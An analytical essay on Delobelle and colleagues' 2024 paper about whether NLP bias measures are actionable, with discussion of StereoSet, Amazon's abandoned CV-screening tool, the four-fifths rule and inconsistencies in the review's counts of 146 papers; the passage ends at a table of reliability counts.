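# Actionable bias evaluation in language technology: "Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom" by Pieter Delobelle and colleagues

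## What does it mean for a bias measure to be actionable?

Bias evaluation is a part of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. Researchers test whether a system demeans some social groups, serves them worse than others or repeats stereotypes about them. Over the past decade they have published many such tests, most of which produce a number.

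Suppose a company wants to build a product on a language model. Its engineers run a published bias test, and the model scores 0.3, where 0 is best. They can train the model further, filter its output, pick a different model or ship the product as it is. They can't use the score to choose unless somebody on the team knows who would be harmed by a model that scores 0.3, how badly, and whether 0.2 would be any better for those people.

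In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, presented at the NLP conference EMNLP in 2024, Pieter Delobelle, Giuseppe Attanasio, Debora Nozza, Su Lin Blodgett and Zeerak Talat define *actionability* as the degree to which a measure's results enable informed action. They checked 146 papers that propose bias measures to see whether they provided the information that such action requires.

### The parts of a bias measure

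A bias measure is one or more metrics together with the dataset they run on. For example, BERT, an influential language model from Google, learned by guessing missing words. In an example from *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022), BERT fills the gap in "___ is a doctor" with "He" at a probability of 62% and "She" at 32%. One could turn this into a measure by putting fifty occupations into the same sentence, subtracting the probability of "She" from that of "He" each time (a difference of 30 percentage points for "doctor"), and averaging the differences.

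This measure is meant to capture gender stereotyping of occupations. Nobody can observe stereotyping directly in a model, and social scientists call something unobservable like this a *construct*. The *operationalisation* is the procedure that turns the construct into a number. Here it consists of the chosen sentence, the fifty jobs, the two pronouns and the subtraction.

*Validity* concerns whether the number captures stereotyping and supports the uses people make of it. This can be doubtful even in so simple a case, because BERT may prefer "He" at the start of any sentence, whatever the job. Keita Kurita and colleagues designed a score that corrects for this general preference, leaving only the link between pronoun and job. Researchers who tested a Dutch model in 2020 expected such links in a language with grammatical gender, and instead treated the general preference for male pronouns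 as the sign of bias.

*Reliability* covers whether similar inputs give similar results and how uncertain a result is. If a trivial rewording of the sentence shrank the 30 points to 5, the original result would reflect the wording more than the model.

### What critics had found by 2022

The 2024 paper followed several years of complaints about bias measures, some of them from researchers who worked on it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP (coincidentally the same number as the later review) and found that most did not say what they meant by the word. For instance, some researchers used "racial bias" to describe how close African American names lie to unpleasant words inside a model, while others used it to describe whether a toxicity detector rates African American English as more offensive. These are different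 faults, and they hurt different people. The papers' methods also often did not match their motives. Thirty papers invoked allocational harms, which arise when a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing such harms. Far more measured stereotyping, which is a representational harm. Representational harms arise when a system demeans a group, shows it less favourably than others or ignores it.

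Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) supplied the terms "construct" and "operationalisation", which it took from the quantitative social sciences. It argued that many harms come from a mismatch between the two. One example is a type of model that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The construct was need for care, and the operationalisation was the cost of care. Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, and so had cost less. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade the output of other models.

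The third critique, by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, was an experiment on the sentence frames, or templates, that researchers use for testing single words. These templates are supposed to be "semantically bleached", meaning that they add nothing to the result. The group drew 20 random samples of occupations, computed a gender bias score for BERT on each, and found that different templates often ranked the samples differently. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07). The correlation between "It is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" was −0.48, so samples that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other.

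Much of this disagreement depended on the choice of *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a model represents a word or sentence. The templates disagreed when Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues used an embedding of the whole sentence, and agreed much better when they used the embedding of the target word alone. In their abstract, they also report that bias measures depend on seed words, the words that stand for the groups and traits under test, such as "woman" or "nurse". That finding comes from Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, as is clear from the 2021 preprint of *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. The group itself compared templates and embeddings.

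They then compared whole metrics across five language models and found no tangible evidence that bias inside a model correlates with bias in the tasks people use it for. This comparison would be weak evidence on its own because it has only five data points. But *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) also reports, using 19 models, that the two kinds of metric do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy datasets and mismatched metrics. This is a problem for the engineers with their 0.3, because a different published test might well have ranked their model differently.

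### Informed action, and who can take it

"Action" in the 2024 definition covers decisions and interventions. A developer might retrain a model, add safeguards or redesign the system around it; a company might decide not to deploy; a government might regulate. Deciding to go ahead with deployment also counts, provided the decision rests on what the result means. The cost-based healthcare models were easy to act on, and healthcare providers did act on them, but those actions were not "informed" because the people in charge misunderstood what the scores represented.

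People have very different options for acting on a bias measure's results. Developers can work on the model itself. Company leaders can pay for that work, delay a launch or retire a system. Regulators can write new rules or apply existing ones. Someone who uses a system, or whose application it processes, may only be able to refuse it or organise with others. Delobelle and colleagues therefore advise designers of a measure to consider which of these people it should serve. A score with no upper or lower limit may help a developer compare two versions of a model, but be of little use to a regulator unless someone has linked its values to actual harm.

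Delobelle and colleagues also admit that their definition may be too loose or too strict. It seems more likely to be too loose, because almost any number lets somebody act, even if only by investigating further, and the definition does not specify whose action counts. It works better if one always names the person who would act, since the same measure can be actionable for a developer and useless to an applicant.

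Fan and Wang (2026) have since used "actionable" in a narrower sense. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* asks when the statistical evidence for a gap between groups is strong enough to justify intervening. Their procedure uses the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a threshold that matters, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group to recommend mitigation, more data, monitoring or no action. In 38 audits of benchmark data, a rule that looked only at the gap recommended mitigation 32 times and theirs did so 8 times. In 20 audits, their procedure recommended more data where the gap-only rule recommended mitigation. No benchmark records whether an intervention would have been right, so these counts don't show whether the recommendations were correct. The procedure also assumes that someone has already decided the gap matters.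 Fan and Wang say they leave out evidence about measurement validity, where Delobelle and colleagues see much of the problem.

Actionability also overlaps with three older ideas, and it helps to see how each can be present without it:

- **Transparency** means that information about a system and its evaluation is open to inspection. A company could publish every probability behind its pronoun test and still leave readers with no idea what size of gap calls for a repair.
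- **Interpretability** means that a person can understand how a system or a score comes about. "He" minus "She" is as easy to understand as a metric can be, and it is still an open question whether closing the gap would help any job applicant.
- **Accountability** means that somebody has to answer for what a system does. An actionable result can support it, by giving outsiders grounds for a demand. Engineers can equally well act on a result that they never publish, and then they answer to nobody outside the firm.

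### Is it validity under another name?

The most serious objection to the term "actionability" is that validity already covers the idea. Jacobs and Wallach hold that establishing validity means showing that measurements are useful as well as meaningful, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. They distinguish seven aspects of validity, three of which are close to actionability.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. A kitchen designer may measure a client's standing height perfectly and set the counter height by it, but if the client uses a wheelchair, the kitchen won't be usable. *Predictive validity* concerns whether the measurements predict other things that should be related to the construct, as height should predict weight to some extent. *Hypothesis validity* concerns whether the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the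 construct. If income is a good proxy for social position, people with low incomes should have worse health, as social scientists have found for people of low social position. Students from wealthy families are an exception, which suggests that income doesn't fully capture social position. Jacobs and Wallach say the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry.

Delobelle and colleagues concede that one could regard actionability as a narrower form of hypothesis validity. In the pronoun test, for example, one hypothesis about the construct is that models with a larger gap write more stereotyped stories. Another is that the stories will become less stereotyped if the team retrains the model until the gap closes, and this is the hypothesis the team needs. On this reading, a measure is actionable when it supports hypotheses about what an intervention would do.

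One reason to give that narrower class its own name is that predicting an outcome and improving it can require different measurements. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site gives the example of a school with little time for testing, where what officials should measure to predict a pupil's later results may differ from what they should measure to improve them. Last year's marks may predict this year's very well without helping a teacher decide what to teach. A bias measure could likewise pass every predictive check and not help anyone fix the system. But this only shows that hypotheses about interventions are a special kind of hypothesis, and hypothesis validity still covers them.

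A better reason to separate actionability from validity is that actionability, in the 2024 paper's sense, depends on what a measure's creators write down and on who is reading. The usual account of validity covers these less. If the creators of a thoroughly validated measure never published its range or the models they built it for, the measure would be just as valid, but a stranger who got a score of 0.3 could do nothing sensible with it. Jacobs and Wallach had already insisted that people state their assumptions before using a measurement, and had promised "concrete, actionable avenues" for reducing harm, so the idea already existed, but the label was new or nearly new. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), researchers coded earlier papers for seven desirable properties of measures and found actionability mentioned only in the 2024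 paper. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly lists usability as a separate criterion from validity, reliability and feasibility.

Actionability adds little to measurement theory. It is more useful as a practical requirement for people who publish bias measures. It cannot replace validity, because a clear and complete report on a measure of the wrong thing would make it easier to take the wrong action.

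### Amazon's CV-screening tool

Delobelle and colleagues illustrate actionability with a hiring tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. The public account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh developed models that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed".

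Amazon then edited the programs to ignore the particular terms, shut the project down, and disbanded the team. At first this looks like a good example of results that enable action. The engineers knew which words caused the bias, so they knew what to edit. They could not have learned this from a single overall bias score. They also knew the repair was limited, because the models might find other ways of sorting candidates that discriminated just as much.

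Delobelle and colleagues date the end of the team to 2018, the year of the Reuters report, but according to Dastin, Amazon had disbanded it by the start of 2017. The case is also a weaker example of action on bias because Dastin's sources said that gender bias was not the only problem. Faulty data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and Amazon closed the project with the technology "returning results almost at random". A company would abandon a tool like that even if it treated men and women alike. Of the three actions, only the first, the editing, was clearly a response to the bias. For the other two, bias was at most one reason among several, and we can't tell from the report how much it mattered.

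It is also unclear how much anyone relied on the tool. The people Dastin spoke to said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them. In the version Arab News carried, Amazon declined to comment. In the fuller Reuters text, the company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The Amazon case is a stronger example on the question of who could act. Amazon's engineers and executives had the results by 2015, but the public learned of them only in October 2018, from a journalist. Until then, a woman whose CV had lost stars for mentioning a women's chess club could not complain or withdraw her application on that ground, and a regulator had nothing to investigate. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that suing an employer over automated hiring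 could be extremely hard, since candidates might never know that the employer had used it.

Delobelle and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which measures Amazon used. The engineers may have run a formal bias test or simply read through the terms the models weighted most heavily. The example therefore shows people acting on a discovery of bias, but not whether any published bias measure would have enabled them to act.

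## What must a bias measure report before anyone can act on its score?

Delobelle and colleagues list five *desiderata* that a bias measure should provide and justify: its motivation, the underlying bias construct, the interval and ideal result, the intended use, and its reliability. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) had already covered much of this list in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, where they gave creators of bias measures questions about motivation, harms, culture, suitable tasks and how the metric works. But they did not ask for an ideal value or a margin of error.

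*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a well-known measure, can serve as an example for all five. It has 16,995 test items about 321 genders, professions, races and religions. Half of the items give the model a sentence with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three ways to fill it: a stereotype ("soft"), an anti-stereotype ("determined") and an unrelated word ("fish"). The other half give it a sentence about somebody and three possible next sentences. The *stereotype score* is the percentage of items in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype. The ideal score is 50.

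### Motivation

The motivation is the need that a new measure addresses. Unless a paper states the motivation, a team can't decide whether to use its measure or one of the many others. Delobelle and colleagues give three examples: measuring direct discrimination, adapting to a new culture and extending to a new language.

Nadeem and colleagues complained that earlier tests used artificial sentences such as "This is a man", relied on lists of pleasant and unpleasant words that researchers fixed in advance, and could not handle terms of more than one word, such as "construction worker". Anyone who shares these complaints has a reason to choose StereoSet.

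It can be hard to judge whether a motivation is clear. Delobelle and colleagues take their "direct discrimination" example from a 2019 paper by Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian, but their appendix lists that paper among those with an unclear motivation or none. The appendix also lists the poor reliability of existing measures as StereoSet's motivation, although most of the complaints above are about validity. Creators could prevent such confusion by naming a decision that people could not make with existing measures.

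### The bias construct

The creators should also say which harm they want to capture, who suffers it and what counts as an instance. If they only write "immigrant bias", an example that Delobelle and colleagues criticise, nobody can decide which fault to repair. Dev and colleagues found a similar problem in a test that combines nationalities with adjectives. The test mixes stereotypes, such as "Canadians are nice", with disparagement, such as "Uzbekistanis are bad", so a model could do badly on it for either reason.

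Nadeem and colleagues define a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a group. This definition is clear but very broad, covering the caring mother, the nerdy software developer and the Arab terrorist. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, and an item stayed in the dataset if at least three of five other workers agreed on its labels. A sentiment classifier rated 59% of the stereotypes as positive, though it also counted neutral ones as positive.

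The overall score averages over terms, and the dataset has 120 professions but only 12 religions, so professions have ten times the weight. A team worried about religious hatred would learn little from the overall score and should look at the religion items separately.

### Range and scale

To interpret a score, one needs to know what values it can take. Delobelle and colleagues ask for three facts:

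- **The numerical domain.** A count of offensive answers is a natural number, a share of items is a rational number, and a log probability is a real number. This affects which statistical tests make sense.
- **The bounds.** A score of 3 means one thing if the maximum is 5 and another if there is no maximum.
- **The scale.** On a logarithmic scale, they write, 10 might be much worse than 3 but not much better than 20.

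The last example is ambiguous. It works if scores should be compared by ratio, since 10 is more than three times 3 and 20 is only twice 10. But if the score is already a logarithm, equal steps stand for equal ratios in the underlying quantity, so the step from 10 to 20 is larger than the step from 3 to 10. A reader who guesses the wrong scale will reverse the priorities, which is a good reason to state the scale.

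Scores built on log-likelihoods often have no bounds, and an unbounded score can't be read as a fraction of a maximum. Suppose a model gives the stereotypical word "soft" a probability of 0.02 and "determined" a probability of 0.01. The difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.7, which means the stereotype is twice as probable. Interpreting the 0.7 requires a reference point, such as the ideal of 0 or another model's score of 0.4. Even then, as Delobelle and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many more stereotypes the worse model would write. Finding out requires comparing the scores with the harmfulness of what the models produce.

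StereoSet avoids the problem by counting only which option is more probable, so its score always lies between 0 and 100. But a model that gives stereotypes a slightly higher probability gets the same score as one that gives them a much higher probability.

### The ideal result is a value judgement

Delobelle and colleagues call the choice of an ideal result "inherently normative", because it expresses what the creators think a system should do. Their example is the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8 and would generally count as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have had to hire 40 women to reach the threshold.

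Arithmetic alone can't justify choosing a threshold of 0.8 over 0.9, or a ratio over a difference. If the lower selection rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher one, rates of 2% and 1% fail although they are only one percentage point apart, while rates of 50% and 40% pass with a gap of ten points.

The rule's legal standing is also in dispute. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, calls the guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push employers into race-based decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. In July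 2026 the National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November. These developments change what an employer has to do about the same ratio of 0.6.

Strictly speaking, 0.8 is a tolerance. The ideal ratio would be 1, and an employer's ratio can fall to 0.8 before it counts as evidence of a problem. Few real systems hit an ideal exactly, so most decisions depend on the tolerance. Delobelle and colleagues don't list a tolerance as a separate requirement, but they probably should.

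StereoSet's ideal score of 50 is also debatable. It implies that a good model prefers neither a stereotype nor its opposite. Nadeem and colleagues admit that this could be a problem for "The chef made ___ food", where the stereotype is "delicious" and the anti-stereotype is "disgusting".

They also interpret a score of 50 to mean either that the model has no preference for any of the terms or that it chooses equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes overall. These can be very different. On a test with 50 pairs about women and 50 about men, a model that always picks the stereotype for women and never for men scores 50, and a model that picks at random also scores 50 on average.

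The published results include a milder case. RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, came closest to the ideal with 50.5, but that score averages 53.6 on the gap-filling items and 47.4 on the next-sentence items. A combination of three models scored 77.8 for "mother", 74.5 for "African" and 46.6 for "Muslim". Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah discuss the same problem in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021), which covers measures of how well systems work for different groups. They recommend reporting each group's result separately, because an average signals bias concisely but doesn't show which group is affected.

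To catch models that pick at random, Nadeem and colleagues add a language modelling score (*lms*), the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. They combine it with the stereotype score (*ss*):

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A perfect model gets 100 and a random one gets 50. The formula includes another value judgement about how much stereotyping to accept in return for better language. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a stereotype score of 56.4 and a language score of 83.6, for a combined score of 73.0. RoBERTa-base stereotypes less, but its language score is only 68.2 and its combined score is 67.5, so a team choosing by the combined score would pick GPT-2 even though it stereotypes more.

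### Intended use

A bias measure's creators should state the conditions under which its results are meaningful. Otherwise, a team can't decide whether the measure suits its system. Some conditions are technical, such as the type of model being tested. Masked models, such as BERT, fill gaps using the words on both sides, while autoregressive models, such as GPT-2, predict each word from the words before it. Delobelle and colleagues note that StereoSet has scoring methods for both types, whereas CrowS-Pairs, a similar measure, works only for masked models.

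Other technical conditions are easier to miss. BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, but the other models in the StereoSet experiments had no component for this, so Nadeem and colleagues trained one for each model on sentence pairs from Wikipedia. Anyone who runs the next-sentence items on a new model may have to do the same, and the score will partly depend on how well the component is trained. GPT-2 scored 60.4 on the gap-filling items and 52.3 on the next-sentence items, and it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the added component. A team that can see a chatbot's answers but not its probabilities cannot compute the score.

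A bias score also depends on social conditions. StereoSet is in English, and Nadeem and colleagues used only workers in the United States because stereotypes may differ between countries, so a score of 50 is weak evidence about a product for users in India. Nadeem and colleagues also designed StereoSet for pretrained models, which companies usually adapt before selling them to the public.

### Reliability

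If a team retrains its model and the bias score falls from 55 to 52, it can't tell whether the retraining worked without knowing how much the score varies by chance and how much it depends on details such as the wording of the test. Delobelle and colleagues want the creators of a bias measure to explain how they assessed both, for example with repeated tests, margins of error or significance tests.

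Suppose a model picks the stereotype in 55 of 100 pairs (again an invented figure). The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%. That includes the ideal of 50%, so the team can't tell whether the model has any preference. With 400 pairs at the same rate, the interval would run from about 50% to 60%. Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs about the same group probably aren't, which would make the real intervals wider.

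StereoSet is much larger than this. Nadeem and colleagues report no intervals in their main results, but they split the data into development and test sets with different terms, which allows a rough check of how much scores vary. Each of the ten models' overall scores differs by at most two points between the two sets, so a five-point gap between models is probably real, while a one-point gap may well be due to chance.

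The scores for single groups are much less certain. There are about 100 items per religion, so the 46.6 for "Muslim" has an interval of roughly 37 to 56 at best. Nadeem and colleagues could not explain why the model slightly preferred anti-stereotypes here. The interval includes 50, which means no preference, so the model may not have preferred them at all, although the score would still be low next to the same model's average of 63.8 on religion. This makes StereoSet harder to act on, because the group scores that show who is affected are also the least reliable.

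### Four recommendations, and the question of "for whom"

Delobelle and colleagues end with four recommendations for people who create bias measures:

1. **Be clear about motivation, intended use and construct.** Otherwise practitioners may adopt a measure that doesn't fit their case, or pass over one that does.
2. **Relate results to harms.** Creators should describe how a model behaves at the ideal value and at the extremes, and what that does to people. For StereoSet, somebody could have models with scores of 50, 60 and 70 write job references and then check how the references treat different groups.
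3. **Always assess reliability.** People who don't trust a result may decide that they cannot act on it.
4. **Consider the target audience.** Creators should ask who will use the result and what those people are able to do.

The first three mostly restate the five desiderata. The fourth is an addition that explains "Metrics for Whom" in the paper's title. A measure could come with all five pieces of information and still not suit anyone who has to make a decision.

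A developer can use a fall in the log-likelihood score from 0.7 to 0.4 after retraining, but a regulator has to apply one standard to many companies. A limit of 0.4 would be hard to defend unless somebody had shown how models that score above it affect people.

The hiring ratio has the opposite weakness. A regulator can use it because it counts the jobs people did or did not get, but a developer who sees a ratio of 0.6 can't tell which part of the system to change. At Amazon, a regulator would have wanted to know how many women lost interviews rather than which words the models penalised.

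### What a complete report would leave undecided

Delobelle and colleagues warn that, depending on the context, their desiderata might be "necessary" but not "sufficient". Even "necessary" may be too strong, because Amazon's engineers didn't need an ideal result to see that a penalty for the word "women's" was wrong.

The doubt about sufficiency is more serious, because the list does not include evidence of validity. Creators have to say what they want to measure and how reliable the score is, but they don't have to show that the score measures what they intended. Dev and colleagues had already cautioned that documentation "does not ensure the validity" of a measure and may give a false impression of validity.

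This matters for StereoSet, which tests probabilities rather than the text users see. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared measures based on word probabilities with measures based on whether a model classifies one sentence as following logically from another. The two kinds correlated very weakly. Neither was better in all cases, and they recommend using both together with tests of the final application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, had already found across hundreds of models that bias in word embeddings does not reliably track bias in the tasks built on them. Even perfect reporting would not have removed these disagreements between measures.

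A team with a valid score would still not know what to do about the bias. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) notes that StereoSet neither locates a bias inside a model nor offers a way to reduce it. A team with a score of 60 would have to experiment to find out whether retraining or filtering helps. It might also have to accept a model that is worse at language, since the models that were better at language in the StereoSet results generally stereotyped more. No bias measure can settle how much quality to give up for less stereotyping, or who should make that choice.

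## What did the review of 146 papers find, and how solid are its numbers?

Delobelle and colleagues read 146 papers that propose bias measures and recorded which of the five desiderata each paper provides. Most papers report the values a score can take and the value a model should reach. Far fewer justify that target value, specify where the measure applies, or examine its reliability. Some of the published counts contradict each other, but most of the findings hold whichever count is right.

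### Choosing and coding the papers

Nearly all the papers come from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which holds the proceedings of the main NLP conferences. Delobelle and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "fair", "bias" or words beginning with "stereotyp", together with "metric" or words beginning with "eval". Adding a few papers from two earlier surveys brought the total to 1,181.

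Two of the five authors then picked out the papers that introduced a new bias measure. To check that they were applying the same standard, both first screened the same 140 papers. Their agreement, expressed as a Fleiss kappa, was 0.76. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each screener accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% of them by chance (0.25² + 0.75²). Under that assumption, a kappa of 0.76 means that they agreed on about 91% of the 140 papers and disagreed on about 13, which is good for a judgement of this kind.

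The reviewers disagreed about what counts as bias (caricature, for example) and what counts as a new measure. They settled both questions inclusively, accepting any paper that describes itself as dealing with bias or stereotyping and counting a new dataset as a new measure even if it came with an old metric. This makes sense for a survey of available measures, but it also admits papers about "biases" that harm nobody, which can hardly be expected to name a harm.

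For each of the 146 papers, the group then copied out the passages relevant to each desideratum, or noted that there were none. For both the ideal result and reliability, they also recorded yes or no for whether the paper describes it and, if so, whether the paper clearly justifies or assesses it.

The kappa of 0.76 covers only the screening. Delobelle and colleagues give no agreement figure for the coding, although all their results depend on it. Coding is probably the harder task, since it takes more judgement to decide whether a motivation is "clear" than whether a paper contains a new dataset. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and had 46 of the papers coded twice. Their average kappa was 0.524, calculated with chance agreement set at one divided by the number of possible answers. For a question with three possible answers,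 that kappa corresponds to about 68% agreement.

If the bias papers were coded about as consistently, a second team would code many of them differently. Unless one team was stricter throughout, the overall percentages would probably change less, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### What the papers provide and leave out

Delobelle and colleagues report most results as percentages. The table converts them into approximate numbers of papers.

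| Finding | Share of papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| No clear motivation | 20% | 29 |
| Bias construct impossible to identify | 25% | 37 |
| Construct and operationalisation conflated | 24% | 35 |
| Explicit "bias statement" | 36% | 53 |
| No such statement, but a discussion of harms | 15% | 22 |
| Range of possible scores reported | 82% | 120 |
| Ideal result stated | 77% | 112 |
| Ideal result stated and discussed | 25% | 36 |
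| No intended use mentioned | 47% | 69 |
| Use restricted to a particular task or domain | 23% | 34 |
| Reliability discussed | 19% or 41% | 28 or 59 |

The papers do best at reporting facts that follow from a metric's formula. Anyone who defines a score as a percentage has also fixed its range, and usually has an ideal value in mind. Explaining that value takes an extra argument, and only 32% of the papers that state an ideal value attempt one. The review's figures for the range are incomplete. Of the roughly 120 papers that report a range, 58% (about 70) use a bounded one and 12 papers use an unbounded one. Delobelle and colleagues do not describe the ranges in the remaining papers, nearly 40 in all.

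Some of the papers counted as stating an intended use barely do so. One paper on ambiguous questions counts because it says that others could extend the work to evaluate question-answering systems. The 34 more specific papers include one that limits its methods to bilingual word embeddings and languages with grammatical gender, so a team can tell at once whether the measure fits its system.

The motivations vary just as much. Fatma Elsafoury and colleagues justify their measure by pointing out that researchers had paid little attention to slurs and swear words aimed at marginalised groups. Another paper gives as its motivation a "hazard" called LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to outside data, but does not make clear what the danger is.

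"Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom" doesn't report how many papers provide all five pieces of information, but its separate figures give an upper limit. Only 34 papers restrict their use to something concrete and about 36 discuss their ideal result, so at most 34 can do both. If the lower count for reliability is right, at most 28 papers could provide all five, and the real number is probably much smaller.

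Four of the shares for the bias construct (25%, 24%, 36% and 15%) add up to exactly 100%, so these categories probably don't overlap, though Delobelle and colleagues don't say so. In that case, about half the papers explain which harm they mean, and the other half either never make it clear or use the metric in place of an explanation. Papers that use the metric this way often define bias by the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), an older measure of which words lie close together inside a model.

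About a third of the papers with no identifiable construct, or roughly 12, cite the 2020 critique by Blodgett and colleagues, which had asked researchers to define "bias". This doesn't show that the critique had no effect, because the group doesn't compare papers from before and after 2020. It reports only that 72% of its sample is from after 2020. The 36% of papers with a bias statement are a more hopeful sign. Such a statement sets out what behaviour a paper's authors consider harmful and to whom. The workshop on gender bias in NLP recommends that its contributors include one.

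The numbers depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from NLP, machine learning and AI ethics venues and found that 82% do not define bias. They did not accept an example as a definition, which ruled out 61 papers, or a formula, which ruled out the other 94. Accepting examples would lower the failure rate to 94 in 189, or 50%, almost the same as the combined 49% for unidentifiable and conflated constructs in the review of 146 papers. The two samples differ, so the match may be luck. Still, the gap between 82% and the other review's 25% probably comes more from what the reviewers counted as a definition than from how researchers write.

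### Two papers with an alleged mismatch

Delobelle and colleagues also name papers whose measures don't fit their stated aims. Two of these examples are worth checking against the original papers, because they show how much that judgment depends on how a paper is read.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduce a measure of regional bias in *HERB*. They put names of continents, countries and cities into the sentence "People in [region] are [description]", with 112 adjectives and occupations as descriptions, and calculate the probability a model assigns to each sentence. This gives each region a list of 112 numbers. If the lists for a continent's countries differ widely, the continent gets a high bias score.

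The paper's introduction mentions software that marks down women's CVs, which is an allocational harm, while its score measures stereotypes about places. This is the alleged mismatch, and an employer indeed could not learn from the score whether applicants from Mexico lose interviews. But the CVs appear in a single sentence, as an example of why bias matters in general. The paper's real motivation is the lack of a proper measure of regional bias, and the appendix to the 2024 review files it under that heading. Ghosh and Wilson quote the same sentence about CVs as an example of researchers treating bias as bad by definition.

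Li and colleagues also did much of what the review asks for. When they replaced the descriptive words with similar ones, one model's overall score, originally 3.30, stayed between 3.22 and 3.48. To show what the score responds to, they trained BERT on 2,240 biased sentences, and its score rose. When they added "I am from [region]" to posts, a hate-speech detector's accuracy fell from 88% to 84%. They report that models ranked similarly on their measure and on the hate-speech task. These results don't concern hiring, but a content moderation team could use them.

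The other case is a more serious problem for the review. Delobelle and colleagues write that *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) conceptualises bias as social and cultural bias, such as racism, ageism and sexism, and then measures something unrelated. Its tests measure whether words for flowers lie closer to pleasant words than words for insects do, and whether words for musical instruments lie closer to them than words for weapons do.

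This appears to be a misreading, because España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño mention racism, sexism and ageism only to set them aside. They study what they call *human bias*, a preference that people share whatever their culture, such as liking the smell of vanilla. The two tests they chose, on flowers and weapons, fit this construct well. They chose these because they knew of no others that did not involve social groups, and they call the tests on gender and race "not pertinent" to the study.

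España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño think a model that has learned from human writing should associate flowers with pleasant things more strongly than it does insects. In their experiments, this association was weaker in multilingual models and sometimes reversed. They regard this as a defect, but someone who mistook the measure for a test of racism would see it as an improvement.

The wrong example is one of the few codings that outsiders can check in detail, since the appendix gives only the category of motivation for most papers. Another of those few, for Sweeney and Najafian's paper, contradicts the main text. We can't tell from this how many of the 146 papers the group misread, but the shares that rest on fine judgements, especially the 24% for conflated constructs, are less certain than the share of papers that state an ideal value.

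### Where the counts disagree

The largest discrepancy is in the number of papers that discuss any aspect of reliability, even implicitly by printing a confidence interval. The text gives 28, but the paper's own table gives 59. The table below shows those counts by motivation, next to the number of papers that the appendix lists under each heading.

| Motivation for the new measure | Discuss reliability | Papers in the table | Papers in the appendix |
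|---|---|---|---|
| Existing measures are unreliable | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| A missing or new bias | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| A new setting or modality | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Adjusting an existing measure | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A new language | 12 | 27 | 27 |
| Unclear or none | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 59 | 143 | 149 |

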